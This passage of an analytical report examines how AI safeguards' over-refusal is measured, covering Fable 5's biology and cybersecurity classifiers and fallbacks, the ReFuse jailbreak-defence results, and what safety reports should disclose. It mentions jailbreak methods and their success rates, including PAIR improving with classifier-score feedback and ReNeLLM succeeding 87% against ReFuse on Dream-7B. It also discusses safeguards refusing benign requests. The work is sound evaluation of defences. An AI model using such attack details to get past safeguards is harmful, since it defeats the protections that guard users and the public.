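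The benefit of this change is hard to see from Anthropic's own account. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested could reproduce the demonstration attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. Programmers therefore lost some of Fable 5's help because of a change meant to stop it from doing something that other available models could do.

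Anthropic would answer that a classifier needs what it calls a safety margin. Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who narrowly evades the classifier gets routine help but nothing dangerous. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. This is a reasonable way to design a safeguard, and it means that many of the false positives were deliberate. Better technology won't remove all of them, because the developer decides how wide the margin should be.

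### The August biology update

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers to most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and doctors should get more help with clinical work.

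Researchers gained much less. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, still trigger a fallback, and the company says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% drop in biology fallbacks is an average over everyone who asks about biology, so the change could vary widely between users. As an extreme example, suppose health and school questions used to cause 850 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks, and dual-use research caused the other 150. If the new classifier lets through all of the first group and none of the second, fallbacks fall by 85%, but a toxicologist still has as many as before.

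The update also sent flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Opus 5 at 63 on its Intelligence Index and the original Fable 5 at 62. A fallback to Opus 5 may therefore have barely lowered answer quality on questions that needed no special biological skill. Anthropic chose Opus 5 because it is weaker at advanced biology, so researchers whose requests still trigger the classifier are the most likely to notice the difference.

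### Fable 5.1 and later

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that medical and biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. This is presumably the August improvement measured against the original launch, not a further cut. (Two successive cuts of 85% would leave only about 2% of the original fallbacks.)

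The cybersecurity rules also changed, although Anthropic reports in the new model's system card that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on the company's cybersecurity tests. Kelly writes on the blog of the software company Waxell that the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and that Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. Requests for penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, still go to an Opus model. Work like O'Reilly's would therefore still trigger a fallback, but programmers checking their own code for flaws should now get more help.

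Outsiders can't easily confirm the improvement, because Artificial Analysis measured the use of fallback models differently in June and September. On its Intelligence Index, it reported that they handled 8% of tasks in June and produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens in September. Answers to science questions are often much shorter than the output of a long agent task, so 8% of tasks could easily have produced 4% of the tokens in June too. The index had probably also changed, since the original Fable 5 scored 64.9 on it in June and 62 in the September comparison.

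Kelly also reports results that come close to the missing comparison with Mythos. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for trusted users, scored 60.9%. If both figures come from the same tasks and settings, the stricter safeguards lowered the score by 5.1 percentage points, or about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos 5.1 completed. Mythos 5.1 has some safeguards too, so the drop compared with a model that has none could be larger.

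A newer pair of scores shows a much smaller gap. By November, the latest version was Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. The smaller gap doesn't show that the safeguards improved between 5.1 and 5.2, because the tests are different and the science tasks may include little that the classifiers would flag.

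Fable 5.2 still diverts many biology and cybersecurity requests. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards through verification programmes. In most of Anthropic's apps, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, which also handled them at launch in June. Fable has improved twice since then, so a user whose harmless cybersecurity request is flagged probably loses more answer quality now than at launch, even if such mistakes have become rarer.

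## How the choice of test changes the verdict on a safeguard

The fallback rates that testers measured for Fable 5 can't show how much the choice of requests affected them, because the testers also used different software and counted different units. Researchers got better evidence by testing the same safeguard, on the same model, with two sets of benign prompts.

### One defence, two benign tests

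In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested several defences against jailbreaks on both ordinary and borderline prompts. They used diffusion language models, which start from a blank answer and fill it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The ordinary prompts were 180 science exam questions, 180 mathematics problems and 180 short programming tasks. The 180 borderline prompts came from XSTest.

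Two of the defences only change the prompt. Self-Reminder adds a reminder about safety, and RPO adds a suffix that training has tuned to resist attacks. ReFuse, the researchers' own method, uses two small classifiers. One reads the model's internal states for the prompt, and the other reads its states for the answer while that is still blank. If their harmfulness scores are p₁ and p₂, ReFuse refuses when

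λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂ ≥ τ

where λ is the weight on the prompt classifier and τ is the threshold. ReFuse+ is a cheaper version that gets both scores from a single pass through the model.

The results below are for a model called LLaDA-8B. The attack column averages nine sets of harmful requests, most of them jailbreaks.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary prompts refused | XSTest prompts refused |
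|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.29% | 0% | 12.22% |
| RPO | 43.46% | 0.19% | 28.33% |
| Self-Reminder | 28.41% | 0.93% | 20.56% |
| Prompt classifier alone | 11.27% | 0.37% | 12.22% |
| ReFuse | 3.31% | 0.74% | 15.56% |
| ReFuse+ | 4.17% | 4.63% | 15.56% |

On ordinary prompts, RPO and Self-Reminder both appear to do almost no harm. On XSTest, Self-Reminder raises the refusal rate by 8.34 percentage points and RPO raises it by 16.11. Of the defences in the table, RPO has the lowest refusal rate on ordinary prompts and the highest on XSTest.

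RPO led to one refusal on 540 ordinary prompts and ReFuse to four, a difference that could easily be chance. On the 180 borderline prompts from XSTest, RPO led to 51 refusals and ReFuse to 28, which is probably not chance. So the ordinary prompts can't really separate the two defences, but ReFuse clearly does better on the borderline ones and also stops far more attacks.

XSTest is not always the more sensitive test. ReFuse+ refuses exactly as many XSTest prompts as ReFuse does, but it refuses 25 ordinary prompts, compared with 4 for ReFuse. Twenty of those 25 are science exam questions, 11.11% of the science set. A developer who relied on XSTest would have chosen ReFuse+, the cheaper version, without noticing the additional refusals.

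The pattern also depends on the model. On Dream-7B, another diffusion model, Self-Reminder barely changed XSTest refusals (27.49%, compared with 28.33% without it) but raised refusals of mathematics problems from 2.22% to 6.67%, the opposite of what the LLaDA results would suggest.

A refusal rate also depends on which prompts are counted. Hazimeh and colleagues left out prompts where the model gave an invalid answer or the judge model couldn't decide. They report that RPO refused 57.97% of XSTest prompts on Dream-7B, a rate that is impossible if all 180 prompts were counted. The largest sample that fits is 138 prompts, with 80 refusals, so at least 42 must have been left out. If 138 is the right count, the share of all 180 prompts that got no usable answer could be between 44% and 68%, depending on what happened to the missing ones. Because invalid answers are excluded, a defence that garbles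 its answers can have a lower refusal rate than one that declines the same prompts.

### What the Fable 5 system card tested

Anthropic (2026) reports "very low rates of over-refusal" in the system card for Fable 5. The test uses single prompts that concern sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without deployment safeguards, and Fable 5 with its classifiers and the switch to Opus 4.8 turned on.

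| Model | Benign prompts refused, API with no system prompt | Benign prompts refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% (± 0.02) | Not available there |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% (± 0.01) | 0.49% (± 0.07) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35% (± 0.04) | 0.49% (± 0.05) |

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers diverted most biology questions, a range that the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called "(sometimes comically) broad". The API figures show no harm to users from the same classifiers, since Fable 5 refused no more than the unguarded model did.

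Both can be true because the test measures something else. Its prompts come from areas of Anthropic's usage policy, such as violence, child safety and elections, that are unlikely to trigger a biology or cybersecurity classifier. It also counts a refusal only when the model "declined to engage with" a prompt. Opus 4.8 still answers a diverted question about photosynthesis, so that question would probably not count as a refusal even if it were in the test.

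The refusal rates weakly suggest that few prompts were diverted to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had handled every prompt, Fable 5's API refusal rate would have been close to Opus 4.8's own 0.35%. The actual rate of 0.01% suggests that Opus 4.8 handled at most about 3% of the prompts, or 6% at the top of the margin of error. This assumes that Opus 4.8 refuses diverted prompts as often as others, which may not be true.

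The two columns also lead to different verdicts on the models. On the API, Opus 4.8 refuses 35 times as often as Fable 5, while on claude.ai they refuse equally often. The main difference between the API and claude.ai is the system prompt, which Anthropic had revised to make Fable 5 more careful about subjects such as self-harm and drug doses. On these topics, then, the safeguard that visibly adds refusals is the system prompt rather than the more widely discussed classifiers.

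Anthropic separately tested benign cybersecurity work by running 61 dual-use or harmless tasks, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities, ten times each. The model succeeded in 99.64% of runs. But Anthropic ran this test only on Mythos 5, reasoning that Fable 5's classifiers would make it hard to separate the safeguards' interventions from the model's own behaviour. That is a sensible way to study the model, but the result is close to useless for customers, because the public could only use Fable 5, and its classifiers would probably have intercepted many of these tasks.

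Even within one card, "refusal" can mean different things. In the test of political even-handedness, Anthropic found that Fable 5 refused more than other recent models, but most of those refusals were partial answers, such as a short outline followed by counterarguments when the prompt asked for a one-sided essay. A test that counts only a failure to engage as a refusal would presumably have passed many of them.

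Customers seem to have noticed problems that the 0.01% figure didn't measure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists safeguards, along with price and data retention, among the subjects of customer feedback that the new version was meant to address.

### Newer cards and newer claims

OpenAI organises its system cards differently from Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has chapters on safe completions, challenging prompts, jailbreaks, health and performance in cases that users flagged. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, adds safe completions for agents. A safe-completion score doesn't measure the same thing as Anthropic's benign refusal rate. In Yuan and colleagues' version of the measure, a bare refusal counts as a safe answer, so a model that refused everything would get full marks for safety.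 To compare the two companies, a reader needs a helpfulness score or a benign refusal rate as well as the safety score, on prompts that both companies have run.

The same need arises when a developer adjusts a model just before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. The fix was probably reasonable, but judging its effect on ordinary users would require refusal rates on the same benign prompts before and after the change, including some prompts from biologists and security staff.

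Anthropic's *Announcements* dates the company's most recent models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to November 9. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports the company's claim that Fable 5.2 makes about 55% fewer unnecessary safety blocks than the previous version. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* adds that the model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards are supposedly as robust as before. Reporting both claims is good practice, since weakening a classifier also reduces false positives.

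How much a relative drop matters to users depends on the starting rate. A 55% drop in unneeded blocks could mean a fall from 2% of requests to 0.9%, which is 11,000 fewer blocks per million requests. It could also mean a fall from 0.02% to 0.009%, which is only 110 fewer. The reported percentage also depends on who decided that a block was unneeded and on which requests were compared.

### How two safeguards can swap places

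The reversals so far come from real tests with small samples and several moving parts. A made-up example shows the mechanism more clearly. Safeguard A flags 0.1% of everyday requests and 20% of borderline ones. Safeguard B flags 0.5% and 5%. If w is the share of benign requests that are borderline, the overall rates are

R(A) = 0.1%(1 − w) + 20%w

R(B) = 0.5%(1 − w) + 5%w

and they are equal when

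w = 0.4 / (0.4 + 15) ≈ 2.6%

where 0.4 is B's disadvantage on everyday requests and 15 is A's disadvantage on borderline ones, both in percentage points.

| Borderline share of requests | A flags | B flags | Fewer flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.50% | A |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.55% | A |
| 2.6% | 0.62% | 0.62% | Neither |
| 5% | 1.10% | 0.73% | B |
| 50% | 10.05% | 2.75% | B |
| 100% | 20% | 5% | B |

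Testers can reach different verdicts without making any arithmetic errors, because they test on different prompts. A developer that tests on its own traffic will probably prefer A, and an academic who tests on XSTest will prefer B. A researcher who pools equal numbers of ordinary and borderline prompts, wrongly treating that mix as neutral, will also prefer B, by a wide margin.

The crossover point is uncertain. Suppose each safeguard's everyday rate comes from its own sample of 5,000 requests, and its borderline rate from its own sample of 180. The 95% interval for the crossover then runs from about 1.3% to 5% of traffic. If borderline requests make up 2% of traffic, we can't tell from these samples which safeguard flags fewer requests overall.

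Choosing A reduces the total number of flags but concentrates them on fewer people. If 1% of requests are borderline, A flags about 3,000 requests per million and B about 5,450, but two thirds of A's flags fall on those borderline requests. A would flag 6.1% of the requests from someone whose work is 30% borderline, and B would flag 1.9%.

A safeguard may also worsen answers to requests it doesn't flag, and this loss can be larger than the loss from refusals. Suppose an answer scores 8 out of 10 on average, every flag leads to a refusal that scores 0, and 1% of requests are borderline. A's flags then lower the average score by 0.024 points and B's by 0.044. If A also makes each unflagged answer 0.1 points worse, perhaps by adding warnings or leaving out detail, its total loss is about 0.124 points. That is nearly three times B's loss, although A still has the lower flag rate.

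A loss of only 0.02 points per answer would cancel A's advantage. If the score differences between paired answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about 1,800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.1 points, but about 44,000 pairs for a loss of 0.02. A developer with a very low flag rate should therefore be cautious about claiming that its safeguard has no effect on quality.

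One can object to adding these losses together, because one person who loses an 8-point answer counts the same in the average as 80 people who each lose 0.1 points and may never notice. Someone who cares most about people shut out of a service could reasonably choose B even if its average loss were higher. Readers can make that value judgement themselves only if the developer publishes the separate losses as well as the total.

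### What a report needs to contain

Each item in this table changed a verdict, or could have, in one of the cases above or earlier.

| Item | What to publish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for "benign" | Who decided, from what information, and how often they disagreed | Biology questions that Anthropic meant to block don't count as mistakes |
| Weights | The share of each type of request in the average | A and B swap places at 2.6% |
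| Rates by group | Separate results by subject, occupation, language and product | ReFuse+'s 4.63% hides 11.11% on science questions |
| Unit | Requests, sessions, tasks or users | A rate per query looks lower than a rate per conversation |
| Baseline | The same model without the safeguard | LLaDA's own 12.22% on XSTest looks like the defence's fault |
| Uncertainty | Sample sizes, intervals and excluded cases | One refusal in 540 looks better than four |
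| All outcomes | Partial answers, fallbacks, delays, interruptions and answer quality, as well as refusals | Fable 5's diverted questions vanish |
| Protection | Attack results for the same version, threshold and settings | A weaker safeguard looks like a more precise one |

The separate rates for each subject are probably the most valuable of these, because readers can weight them to match their own use. A hospital that knows its mix of requests can calculate its own average from them, which it couldn't do from an overall figure of 0.3%.

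Quality scores also depend on which responses they include. An average over answered requests only can mislead, because the safeguard affects which requests are answered. Vals AI reported two very different scores for the same Fable 5 run, depending on how it treated fallbacks.

A report also has to make clear what each score means. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote some training examples to make a model refuse more harmful requests. The model's score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 on XSTest but rose from 0.644 to 0.764 on the benign part of WildJailbreak. According to the caption, higher is better for every score, so the model appears to have become worse on one benign test and better on the other.

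The WildJailbreak score probably does not measure the share of benign prompts answered, because it fell to 0.288 when Luo and colleagues trained the model to comply more. Their appendix describes higher scores as safer, so the score may count refusals. If it does, both tests show that the model became more restrictive, and their results appear to conflict only because the paper does not define the score.

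A safeguard's protection and its effect on benign prompts must be measured at the same setting, since moving a threshold changes both. Hazimeh's team did this. Compared with the prompt classifier alone, ReFuse cuts successful attacks from 11.27% to 3.31% and raises refusals on XSTest by 3.34 percentage points, so a reader can decide whether that is a good trade. The Fable 5 card is weaker here because its two figures describe different systems. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks against Fable 5 with its classifiers on, but the 99.64% success rate on benign tasks comes from Mythos 5 with the classifiers off.

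The card does provide enough data for a rough comparison of the system prompt's benefits and drawbacks. Moving from the bare API to claude.ai raised the share of harmful prompts that Fable 5 handled safely from 96.94% to 98.51%, and raised the refusal rate on benign prompts by 0.48 percentage points. If a million requests included 1,000 harmful ones and 20,000 benign ones on similarly sensitive subjects, that would mean about 16 fewer harmful answers and 96 more refusals. Those traffic shares are guesses, and the ratio of six added refusals per harmful answer avoided depends on them. Whether that ratio is acceptable also depends on how harmful those 16 answers would have been.

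### Would such a report help attackers?

Developers could object that a detailed report is a guide to a safeguard's weak points. There is some evidence that information about a safeguard helps people get past it. Hazimeh and colleagues tested ReFuse against PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a harmful request, and gave the attacker ReFuse's score for every attempt. After nine rounds it had succeeded with 11.11% of its goals. In the main test, where PAIR got no scores, it succeeded 0.56% of the time. (The attacker also had more attempts in the first case, so the scores don't deserve all the credit.)

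A score for each attempt is much more useful to an attacker than anything in the table above, because it shows whether the last change of wording helped. An overall false-positive rate, or even a rate for all chemistry questions, doesn't show this.

Some findings are more directly useful to attackers, such as Campbell and colleagues' evidence on dropping claims of authorization. Results by type of attack are even more sensitive. With ReFuse switched on, an attack called ReNeLLM still succeeded 87.22% of the time on Dream-7B, so an attacker who saw that result would know to try ReNeLLM first.

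So the objection is stronger against the protection half of a report than against the benign half. A developer could publish refusals, fallbacks and quality losses by group, and share thresholds, individual scores and the most successful attacks only with independent testers, who would confirm that the protection and benign figures came from the same setting. Outsiders would have to trust those testers, but that is a smaller drawback than having to trust the developer alone. Keeping the benign rates secret as well would protect very little, since someone with 120 public exam questions and a Claude account found that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology.
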